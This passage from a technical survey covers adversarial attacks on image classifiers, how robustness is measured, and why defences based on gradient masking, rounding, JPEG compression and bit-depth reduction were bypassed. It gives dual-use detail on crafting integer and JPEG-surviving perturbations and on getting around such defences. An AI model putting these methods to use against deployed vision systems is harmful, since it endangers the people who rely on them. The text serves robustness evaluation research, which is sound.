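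When a model returns only a label, a small change usually leaves that label the same, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The attacker can instead start from a picture that the model already puts in another class and move it towards the original until the label is about to switch back. The attacker then makes small random moves along this border and keeps those that bring the picture closer to the original. Label-only search tends to miss failures that other attacks find. Croce and colleagues cite a public ranking based on RayS, a strong label-only attack, in which models still tended to look more robust than in their developers' own tests.

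### Perturbations that work on other models or other images

An attacker can also avoid querying the target by computing the perturbation on a different network and relying on it to transfer. How well it transfers depends on which network is the source and which is the target. Goodfellow and colleagues computed perturbed digits on an ordinary network and on one trained to resist attack, then tested each set on the other network. Examples from the ordinary network gave the resistant one an error rate of 19.6%, slightly above the 17.9% from its own examples. Examples from the resistant network gave the ordinary one an error rate of 40.9%, less than half the rate from its own examples. Croce and colleagues later found the same pattern across many CIFAR-10 models, where perturbations transferred well in every combination except from robust networks to ordinary ones.

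Perturbed inputs that one network misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to fool other networks too. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's, so Carlini and Wagner raised $\kappa$, the confidence margin in their attack, when they wanted examples that would also fool a second network.

A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that changes the label of most images it is added to. Researchers find one by maximising the average loss over many images instead of the loss on a single image. For a linear classifier, the ordinary attack is universal because the pattern $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ does not depend on the image. The earlier attack on handwritten 3s and 7s was a single pattern, added to one digit and subtracted from the other. Deep networks also have universal patterns, so an attacker can prepare the change without knowing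 what the camera will record.

At the other extreme, a one-pixel perturbation has an L0 norm of 1 and no limit on how much the pixel's colour may change. Such perturbations make ordinary classifiers mislabel many small photographs, where one pixel is a thousandth of the picture, and far fewer large ones. A network's response to one large change can therefore be as abrupt as its response to thousands of tiny ones, and an L-infinity test with a small budget would never detect this sensitivity to a single large change. On a real camera, defective-pixel correction may remove the altered pixel before the network receives the image.

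### What each measure hides

**Robust accuracy**, the usual headline figure, is the share of test images that a model still gets right under every change within the budget. Because it is an average at a single budget, it doesn't show how the model performs at other budgets or how accuracy differs between classes. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues examined, for example, accuracy on deer fell unusually far under L-infinity attack.

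**The smallest successful perturbation** is a distance for each image, zero if the model is already wrong. Take two invented models and five test images:

| | Smallest successful change, in steps | Robust accuracy at 2 steps | At 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1, 2, 6, 9 | 40% | 40% |
| Model B | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 80% | 0% |

Over the four images that each model gets right, the average distance is 4.5 steps for A and 3 for B. A looks safer by this measure, although half of its four images fail at two steps or fewer.

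**The robustness curve** plots robust accuracy against the budget for a single norm, and contains everything in the table. (Some papers plot the share of successful attacks instead, which is the same curve upside down.) The curves of A and B cross, so the better model depends on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that rankings of real models also depend on the budget. When they varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under L-infinity all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Above the standard L-infinity budgets they saw only one pair of curves cross, so much of the reordering under that norm probably happens at smaller budgets, which are the ones that matter for changes of a step or two.

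**The local Lipschitz constant** measures steepness near one image:

$$L(x)=\max_{0<\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{|s(x+\delta)-s(x)|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Let $s(x)$ be the correct class's score minus a rival's at input $x$, and let $L(x)$ be the maximum rate at which $s$ can change within distance $r$ of $x$. If $s(x)/L(x)$ is at most $r$, no perturbation shorter than $s(x)/L(x)$ can make the rival score higher than the correct class. $L(x)$ means little without $s(x)$, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes $L(x)$ ten times larger but changes no label. The true maximum is also hard to find, and sampling a few thousand perturbations usually underestimates it, which makes the calculated safe distance too large.

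For detectors, testers report the **loss of average precision** under attack. A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object enough. Average precision summarises how many real objects the detector finds and how many false boxes it adds, over all confidence thresholds. The loss does not show which objects went missing, and a pedestrian ten metres ahead counts the same as one at the edge of the range. The size of the loss also depends on whether the attack was designed to delete boxes, move them or add false ones.

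A successful attack proves that a model fails on an image, but a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Robust accuracy measured by an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the smallest perturbation found is an upper bound on the true distance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender must show that none does. A certificate gives a lower bound, and the gap between the two bounds is unknown for most networks but occasionally small. For one digit classifier, a proof guarantees 93.32% robust accuracy, and the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered the measured figure to 93.96%.

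### How weak attacks gave false security

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded against it on every image tested.

Many later defences failed because they masked the gradient. Suppose the toy model above first rounds its inputs to whole numbers. The rounded value stays constant between jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search never leaves its starting point. The altered image (96, 100) still causes the same error.

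Athalye and colleagues distinguished three causes of what they called obfuscated gradients, and worked out a way around each:

- Operations such as rounding leave no usable gradient. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but computes the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input.
- Random changes to the image or network make each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
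- Very long computations make the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the long computation.

They then tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks cut the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. One of the other two defences, the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

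Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- One-step attacks do better than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly raises success.

The resistant digit network of 2014 showed the second sign, since examples made for other networks caused it to make more errors than examples made for it. Researchers soon began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn against this, because defences that inject random noise can show none of the five signs even when their apparent robustness comes from obfuscated gradients.

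By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against that particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got around every one, using only known techniques and simpler attacks than those in the original papers. The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had maximised a loss that did not track misclassification well, so even the image with the highest loss could have been classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

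One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the input alters which outputs are kept, so the gradient is nearly useless. The developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Croce and Hein's tests, a good gradient attack lowered robust accuracy to 32.3%, and the gradient-free Square Attack lowered it to 20.4%. Combining several attacks lowered it to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues later reached 7.4% just by running the Square Attack from 30 starting points.

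Flawed tests have continued to make defences look stronger than they are. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work from 2025 in which Kassis and colleagues broke defences that clean an image with a generative model before classifying it. Earlier tests of these defences had used wrong gradients and too few random draws. Talluri also cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings.

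### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In 2019 Carlini and colleagues had published a checklist for testing defences. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), it asks testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, use varied attacks and check that each has converged. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow this advice could go wrong, and they built a test that leaves the user nothing to tune. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that have survived so far:

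1. **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** is projected gradient descent that sets its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and resumes from the best point so far. In the toy model this would stop the endless jumping between 97 and 100.
2. **Targeted Auto-PGD with a different loss** aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
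3. **FAB** looks for the smallest successful perturbation, again for nine target classes.
4. **Square Attack** makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient.

The second attack exists because cross-entropy can fail on a very confident network. When $p_y$ is almost 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Anyone can cause this by multiplying a network's scores by a large constant, which changes no label. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is unaffected. In its untargeted form it is

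$$-\frac{Z_y-\max_{i\ne y}Z_i}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. The constant appears above and below the line and cancels. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.5%, while the targeted version with the new loss left 0%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for every model but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the original evaluation used projected gradient descent from 180 starting points and gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. Even adversarially trained models scored somewhat lower under AutoAttack. Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, for example, fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

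RobustBench publicly ranks models on this test under fixed rules. The rules limit changes to 8/255 under L-infinity and 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 under L-infinity for ImageNet. An L2 length of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, is about 2.3 steps per value. These limits are well above one step, so the ranking does not show how many images a model would misclassify after a one-step change.

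Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model from their ranking because AutoAttack cannot test them reliably: those whose gradients are generally zero, such as models that quantise their input, those with a random component, and those that run an optimisation for each image. Entrants must publish a paper and share their model's weights. If the Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished, the software warns that gradients may be masked. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the ranking then shows the lowest accuracy found.

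*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describe AutoAttack and RobustBench as the standard tools. The full test takes a lot of computation, so researchers often shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB, cut the gradient steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images, which made its scores about half a percentage point higher than RobustBench's.

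### Testing the tests

The software used to run an attack can distort the robustness measurement. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each attack the same number of queries. They scored each attack by how close its robustness curve came to the lowest curve that all the attacks achieved together, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, so a tester using the second library would have overestimated a model's robustness without making any visible mistake. They trace such differences to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

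Scionis and colleagues used the same kind of score to build new combinations of attacks that search for the smallest perturbation. On 13 models not used in the design, with 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 under the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all changes), on 12 under L2 and on 10 under L-infinity. The gain under L-infinity is tiny because AutoAttack already scored above 98% on every model. The clearer benefits are that one run gives the whole curve and that the method also covers L0, which AutoAttack does not. The 100% mark is only the best result of the attacks in the pool, so a new attack could lower it.

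Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the steps of an attack reveal more than its final result. Durgule trained small networks on pictures of clothing and recorded the loss at each of 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Two networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 had similar loss curves, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24% respectively. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that the step at which the network first misclassifies each image is a better one.

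The comparison mixes two budgets, though. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so one would expect similar curves. At that budget, about 85% and 89% of the images that the networks first classified correctly were still classified correctly under attack, so failure times could do little to distinguish the networks either. The experiment does show that testing at one budget can mislead, because the first network lost almost all of its robustness when the budget doubled.

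Other recent work varies the type of attack. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Newer models were more robust on average than older ones, but if the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. This is possible because an attack pushes the model away from the correct label. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models, worst-case robustness was 23.5 percentage points lower than average robustness.

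## What rounding to whole pixel values does to a perturbation

Nearly all the attacks described so far search over fractional pixel values. Such an attack may raise a pixel from 130 to 130.37. A PNG file can store only whole values, so software has to write 130 or 131, and the classifier receives a slightly different image from the one the attacker tested.

### Real and integer adversarial examples

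Bu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Taking Care of the Discretization Problem*, describe the gap by splitting an image classifier into two parts. A normaliser $T$ turns whole pixel values into real numbers, for instance by dividing them by 255, and a network $g$ turns those numbers into a class. The complete classifier is

$$f(d)=g(T(d))$$

where $d$ is an image made of whole numbers. Write $v=T(d)$ for its normalised version. A real adversarial example is a list of real numbers $v'$ close to $v$ with $g(v')\ne g(v)$. An integer adversarial example is an image $d'$ of whole numbers close to $d$ with $f(d')\ne f(d)$. To turn the first into the second, software undoes the normalisation and rounds, an operation written $T^{-1}$. The discretisation problem arises when this changes the network's answer:

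$$g(T(T^{-1}(v')))\ne g(v')$$

An attacker who could feed real numbers directly into the network would not need to round the perturbation, but Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) argue in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that this is seldom realistic. Someone who knows the weights can give any input to a private copy of the network, but the system under attack runs elsewhere and accepts image files. That system may produce fractional values when it resizes a loaded photograph, but the attacker cannot change the values at that stage.

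Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial examples from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% of them proposed attacks whose output was not a valid digital image. They say the simplest defence against most such attacks would be to check whether the input has whole pixel values.

### Small changes disappear or grow

The original image already consists of whole numbers, so rounding the altered image amounts to rounding the perturbation $u$:

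$$R(x+u)=x+R(u)$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the same amount. If that amount is below half a step, rounding restores the original image exactly. If it is between half a step and a whole step, rounding enlarges every change to a whole step, so a change of 0.51 steps nearly doubles.

In the linear classifier used earlier as an example, moving all 150,528 values by one step in the right directions shifted the score by 5.9. A photograph that scores +2 therefore gets the wrong label if each value moves 0.34 steps in those directions. An attacker who moves each value 0.4 steps lowers the score to about −0.4 and counts the attack as a success, but saving the picture rounds every value back to the original, which returns the score to +2.

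Attacks that look for the shortest perturbation change some values more than others. A common approximation treats the rounding error as independent noise with a variance of 1/12 of a squared step, as in the camera model. If the perturbation has L2 length $\rho$ and the image has $n$ values, the expected squared length after rounding is then

$$\mathbb{E}(D^2)=\rho^2+\frac{n}{12}$$

Bonnet and colleagues show that this formula, under which rounding always lengthens a perturbation, fails for small perturbations because the rounding error then depends on the change. When a value moves by less than half a step, the rounding error is exactly the opposite of the movement and cancels it.

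They worked out the correct expectation for a perturbation that points in a random direction. On images with 268,203 values, rounding shortens the perturbation whenever $\rho^2/n$ is below about 0.08, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.28 steps per value. With so many values, the individual changes follow a bell curve almost exactly, and this gives the following figures:

| Root-mean-square change before rounding, in steps | After rounding, by the formula | After rounding, correct | Values that still change | Score shift that survives |
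|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | almost 0 | almost none | almost none |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 7% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 32% | 99% |

The last column applies to a linear classifier whose weights follow a bell curve, attacked with the shortest perturbation, which changes each value in proportion to its weight. At 0.1 steps, rounding removes the whole attack. At 0.5 steps it removes almost nothing, because the rounding errors largely average out over so many values. The shortest perturbations against ordinary photograph classifiers tend to be small enough for rounding to weaken them seriously.

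### How often a saved image stops working

Bu and colleagues examined 35 published methods for finding adversarial examples and concluded that the discretisation problem affects 29 of them (one passage in their paper counts 28). For 23 methods, they found no setting that would easily avoid the problem. They then ran 20 publicly available tools with default settings and compared success before and after rounding. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half.

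Rounding to whole pixel values cut the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack from 100% to 10% on photographs from ImageNet. DeepFool, which also looks for the shortest perturbation, fell from 100% to 23%, and a label-only attack that moves along the border between two classes fell from 100% to 28%. All three attacks stop close to the border, so a small disturbance can easily return the image to its correct class.

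By contrast, a many-step version of the fast gradient sign method lost none of its successes to rounding, because it changes pixel values in whole steps. The same method lost 90% of its successes when Bu and colleagues ran it in Foolbox, a software library. By default, Foolbox moves each successful image back towards the original until it is only just adversarial, which reintroduces fractional pixel values. The percentages do not rank the tools fairly, since the tools attacked different networks and each ImageNet test used only about 100 photographs.

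The problem also affects verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that no adversarial example exists and return one if the proof fails. One verifier returned adversarial examples for 42 of 100 handwritten digits, but none of these examples was still adversarial after rounding. The verifier's results were correct for the network $g$, but they did not show that the complete classifier $f$ would fail on any stored image.

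Carlini and Wagner had described the problem in 2016 and expected rounding to degrade their examples only slightly. When rounding undid an attack, they changed one pixel value at a time until the label was wrong again, and this never failed. The code that Bu and colleagues first tested apparently lacked this repair, because they later obtained a version with it from Carlini. Its absence may explain the fall to 10%. On handwritten digits, the later version succeeded much more often after rounding than the first, without a larger perturbation. Rounding therefore greatly weakens an attack only if the attacker does not allow for it.

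### Choosing which way to round

The more efficient remedy is to use the gradient to choose whether to round each value up or down. Bu and colleagues tried a simple version that always rounds in the direction that increases the error. It raised the success of Carlini and Wagner's attack after rounding from 10% to 82%, but DeepFool's rose only from 23% to 36%. Averaged over four attacks, the mean squared change became 1.9 times as large.

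Bonnet and colleagues keep the change smaller by weighing the size of each change against its effect. For every value, their method considers the two whole numbers on either side of the computed change $u_j$ and picks the one, $e_j$, that minimises

$$e_j^2+\lambda\,g_j\,e_j$$

Here $g_j$ measures how much raising the value by one step increases the correct class's lead over its rival. With $\lambda=0$, the method picks the smaller change, and every change below one step disappears. With a very large $\lambda$, it always rounds in the direction that reduces the lead. The method searches for the smallest $\lambda$ that makes the network give a wrong answer. On ImageNet, this search took at most 18 runs of the network per image.

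The following invented example has five pixel values, and "dog" leads by 1.0 in the original image:

| Value | Effect of one step up on the lead | Computed change | Nearest whole number | Gradient-aware rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | −0.78 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.5 | −0.43 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.2 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.1 | +0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| **Lead of "dog" afterwards** | | **−0.10** | **+0.10** | **−0.40** |

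After ordinary rounding, the model still classifies the picture as a dog, by a small margin. Gradient-aware rounding changes the two values with the largest effect by one whole step each and leaves the other three unchanged. The result is an adversarial example with integer pixel values, although the perturbation's L2 length is 1.4 steps instead of 1.0.

A real network is nonlinear, so its gradient changes as the attack alters the image. Bonnet and colleagues saw this when they used the very large $\lambda$ after a fast gradient sign attack on ResNet-18. About half of the values returned to their original level, because the gradient at the altered image no longer matched the direction in which the attack had moved them. The method therefore recalculates the gradient before rounding and checks each candidate on the network itself.

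### Half a step on average

Bonnet and colleagues tested their rounding method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Rounding to the nearest whole number ruined every attack they tried on ResNet-18, but their method kept success rates nearly as high as without rounding and even improved the fast gradient sign method. The differences between strong and weak attacks, which are clear when pixel values can be fractions, became tiny.

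They also found that moving every value by exactly one step with the fast gradient sign method was enough to fool ResNet-18 on almost all the photographs. ResNet-50, a deeper and more accurate network, needed more than one step per value before this simple attack reached 90% success. With gradient-aware rounding, the attack passed 90% at a root-mean-square change of only half a step. Since

$$\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot 1^2+\tfrac34\cdot 0^2}=\tfrac12$$

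this is equivalent to changing a quarter of the pixel values by one step and leaving the rest as they were. In a photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, that is about 67,000 of the 268,203 values.

The result was very different for a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training. Bonnet and colleagues show four photographs on which they attacked both networks with projected gradient descent and their own rounding:

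| Photograph | Wrong label | Ordinary ResNet-50, root-mean-square change in steps | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | Doormat | 0.32 | 6.91 |
| Baseball | Golf ball | 0.51 | 9.68 |
| Zebra | Spiral | 0.42 | 8.79 |
| School bus | Trolley | 0.45 | 11.82 |

The changes needed to fool the trained network were about 19 to 26 times larger, and people can see them. Bonnet and colleagues picked these pictures because the distortion was visible, so the typical ratio may be lower. The training also reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs from 92.7% to 69.1%.

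Ordinary rounding undid the attack on three of the four pictures even for the trained network, although changes of 7 to 12 steps are far too large to round to zero. This is probably because the attack stops just past the decision boundary, where even the small random error from rounding can change the answer back. The failure of an attack after rounding therefore doesn't show that the network is robust, since a slightly different set of whole numbers, sometimes with a smaller total change, fooled it.

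Attackers without access to the gradient can search among whole numbers from the start. Bu and colleagues built such an attack that needs only the class probabilities. It tries a set of whole-number perturbations, compares the more successful ones with the rest, and uses the differences to narrow the range from which it draws new values. Within the limits they set, it succeeded on nearly 100% of images. In their illustration each pixel value could move by up to 20 steps, so the result does not show that one-step changes are equally easy to find without the gradient.

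### File formats

Whether a perturbed image is rounded depends on its file format. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *DMS* that JPEG, PNG and BMP files store whole numbers, whereas TIFF and OpenEXR files can also store fractions. Most image collections for training and testing networks use JPEG, PNG or BMP.

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways of converting the output of Carlini and Wagner's attack to whole pixel values on three ImageNet classifiers. The attack succeeded 25% to 34% of the time after rounding to the nearest whole number, and 75% to 82% after cutting off the decimals, even though that is the cruder method. Cutting off decimals probably does better because it turns a change of −0.1 into a full step down but removes a change of +0.1, so about half of the perturbation survives, much enlarged. Gradient-aware rounding, followed by a second pass of one-step adjustments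 where needed, achieved 95% to 98%.

Rounding mattered less for the other six attacks tested on the same networks, which had a much larger budget and kept 85% to 99% of their successes after ordinary rounding. It mattered least for perturbations computed on one network and used against another, where gradient-aware rounding improved success by only about one percentage point on average. Perturbations that transfer are usually larger than the smallest one that fools the original network, so losing fractions of a step makes little difference.

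### JPEG rounds something else

JPEG compression represents an image as a combination of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each one. It rounds fine patterns more coarsely than broad ones, so even a perturbation that changes pixels by whole values can disappear. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small fast-gradient-sign perturbations but could not reverse larger ones.

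This made JPEG compression look like an easy defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that Guo and colleagues recommended it as very effective, and that Shin and Song then bypassed it by replacing the compression with a version that has a usable gradient. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which protects photographs from misuse by image generators, ignores the rounding when it computes the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did. The search then shifts the perturbation into broad and medium-sized patterns, which compression preserves.

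Bonnet and colleagues later extended their method to JPEG in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (2022), where they choose the direction of rounding for the strengths of the wave patterns instead of the pixel values. They report that this adds no distortion and that the resulting files also challenge compression-based defences. Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, also applies perturbations directly to these strengths.

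An attack that isn't designed to survive compression may still become much less effective. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested black-box attacks that made a classifier label cats as dogs. SimBA alters an image through many small, separate changes, and very few of its images still worked after JPEG compression. The Square Attack did better and ECLIPSE did best, probably because both produce coarser patterns.

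Stronger compression can protect less, because it also damages the image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacked programs that detect AI-generated images, using budgets of 2 to 8 steps. Light compression, at quality 90, helped the detectors slightly, but stronger compression harmed them more than it helped.

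Compressing a picture before the attacker alters it removes none of the perturbation and may make the attack easier. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports that JPEG alone lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 80% to 66%. A fast-gradient-sign attack then lowered it to 33%, compared with 52% when the same type of attack started from uncompressed pictures. The two tests were not evenly matched, but the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper imply that the uncompressed pictures had changed more, so a stronger perturbation is a less likely explanation for the lower accuracy on compressed pictures.

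### What an attacker can still do to a digital image

Rounding to whole pixel values means that nobody can change a stored value in a digital image by less than one step. An adversarial example that relies on smaller, fractional changes shows that the network can be fooled, but it threatens the complete classifier, which includes the rounding, only if a whole-number version also works. Tests that count successes before saving the image therefore overstate the danger from that attack.

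This limit still leaves an attacker many possible images to choose from. If each of 150,528 values may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are about $10^{71{,}820}$ of them. Gradient-aware rounding finds harmful ones with little extra computation, and its success on ResNet-50 shows that changing fewer than half of the values can be enough. Deliberately reducing an image's bit depth is meant to make the steps larger, which would force an attacker to make larger changes.

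The guarantee also depends on the perturbation being added after the camera has rounded its pixel values. Light entering the lens can change by any fraction of a step, and the camera can record a rise of even 0.3 steps if it affects enough pixels.

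## Coarser inputs and low-precision networks as protection

Rounding a picture more coarsely, for example to 16 levels, before the network receives it ought to erase small perturbations. Engineers also round a network's weights and intermediate results, storing them in 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, so that the network runs on small, low-power chips. Both practices are called quantisation, but they serve different purposes and either can be used without the other. A 4-bit network, for example, may still receive a full 8-bit picture.

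### Sixteen levels instead of 256

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, proposed reducing the bit depth of the input. For a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 and a depth of $i$ bits, the rounded value is

$$T(x)=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}$$

With 4 bits there are 16 levels, which on the usual scale are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. A pixel value of 136 is exactly a level, so an attacker can move it up to eight steps either way without any effect. A value of 127 is less safe. It rounds to 119, but raising it by one step to 128 makes it round to 136, which changes the output by 17.

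Moving all 150,528 values in a photograph by one step in the most damaging directions shifted the earlier linear classifier's score by 5.9. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 255, rounding to 16 levels leaves this shift about the same. About one value in 17 crosses a threshold and jumps by 17 steps, while the others do not change, so the average change is still one step. An attacker who knows the levels can change only the values that will cross a threshold, which cuts the L2 length of the perturbation from 388 steps to about 94.

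The first results nevertheless looked good. Xu and colleagues attacked 100 images per method, stored the results as 8-bit pictures, and then reduced the bit depth:

| Images and new depth | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | Accuracy under the fast gradient sign method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 bit | 99.4%, 99.3% | 0%, 83% | 54%, 92% |
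| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 94.8%, 93.1% | 0%, 84% | 15%, 21% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 69.7%, 68.0% | 10%, 84% | 1%, 5% |

The attacks were designed without accounting for the rounding. Like rounding to whole steps, the coarser rounding easily undid Carlini and Wagner's short perturbations. It recovered very little against the fast gradient sign method, which moved each value by about four steps on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet, as the linear example suggests.

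Xu and colleagues advised against using rounding alone. They noted that with one bit per pixel, an attacker can set every value just above or just below the middle of the range, so that an image that looks plain grey to a person is rounded into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. They instead used rounding to detect attacks, by running the network on both the original picture and a rounded copy and rejecting the picture if the two sets of class probabilities differed too much. Combined with smoothing filters, this check caught 98% of successful attacks on digits and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 21% of those made with the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. It also rejected 4% to 8% of ordinary images. On a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, a 5% rate would mean about 90 false alarms a minute.

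An attack by He and colleagues searched for digit images that fool the classifier without triggering the detector. In Xu and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels by any amount, and on 1% when it could change each pixel by at most 0.3 of the brightness range. The 1% figure may overstate the defence's strength, because the attack's only way of handling the rounding step was to restart from random points.

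### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, ICLR 2018) kept the coarse levels but changed how the network receives them. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, in which the number of ones rises with brightness, like the column in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each position has its own weights, so the network's response to brightness no longer has to be a straight line. Buckman and colleagues meant this to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

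"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" reported that thermometer encoding, combined with adversarial training, raised the best accuracy under white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.20% to 94.30% on handwritten digits.

Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations made on an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack had failed because it lacked a usable gradient. They then ran the real encoding forwards but replaced its abrupt steps with gradual ramps when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy with the encoding alone to 0%, compared with 50% in the original tests. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 30%, well below what the same training achieves without the encoding. They attributed this to the weak attack used during training, which had not prepared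 the network for a stronger one. They bypassed ordinary bit-depth reduction on ImageNet more simply, by treating the rounding step as if it returned its input when computing the gradient.

### When coarse levels can work

The failures left open whether a better choice of levels would help. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, first repeated the bit-depth tests with an attack that approximates the rounding by a smooth curve. On CIFAR-10 they allowed changes of two steps against ordinary networks and eight steps against an adversarially trained one:

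| Levels per value | Ordinary network, clean and robust accuracy | Ordinary network retrained on rounded images | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 95.0%, 4.2% | – | 87.3%, 45.5% |
| 32 | 94.4%, 4.5% | 94.8%, 6.1% | 87.2%, 47.2% |
| 16 | 92.7%, 6.7% | 94.2%, 13.8% | 87.1%, 47.1% |
| 8 | 83.7%, 9.1% | 92.3%, 28.1% | 86.5%, 46.8% |
| 2 | 38.3%, 18.1% | 80.4%, 46.4% | 74.6%, 34.3% |

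Retraining on coarse images gives some protection, and the 28% at eight levels is the best result here for anyone who wants to keep clean accuracy. But adversarial training without rounding kept 45.5% accuracy against changes four times as large. Each figure comes from a single kind of attack, so the true robustness may be lower. On German traffic signs, using 16 levels raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy against eight-step changes from 7.8% to 13.9%, and an adversarially trained network's from 74.3% to 75.7%.

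Evenly spaced levels are chosen without regard to the images. If all images of one class had brightness near 0.6 and all images of another near 1, rounding to 0 or 1 would merge the classes. Chen and colleagues therefore learned a codebook, a palette of colours drawn from the training images. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the most frequent remaining colour to the palette and deletes every colour within a set distance of it. The defence then replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the palette. On CIFAR-10, a palette of 300 colours gave an ordinary network 7.6% robust accuracy, hardly better than 16 evenly spaced levels. Ten colours gave 16.4%, but clean accuracy fell to 42.7%.

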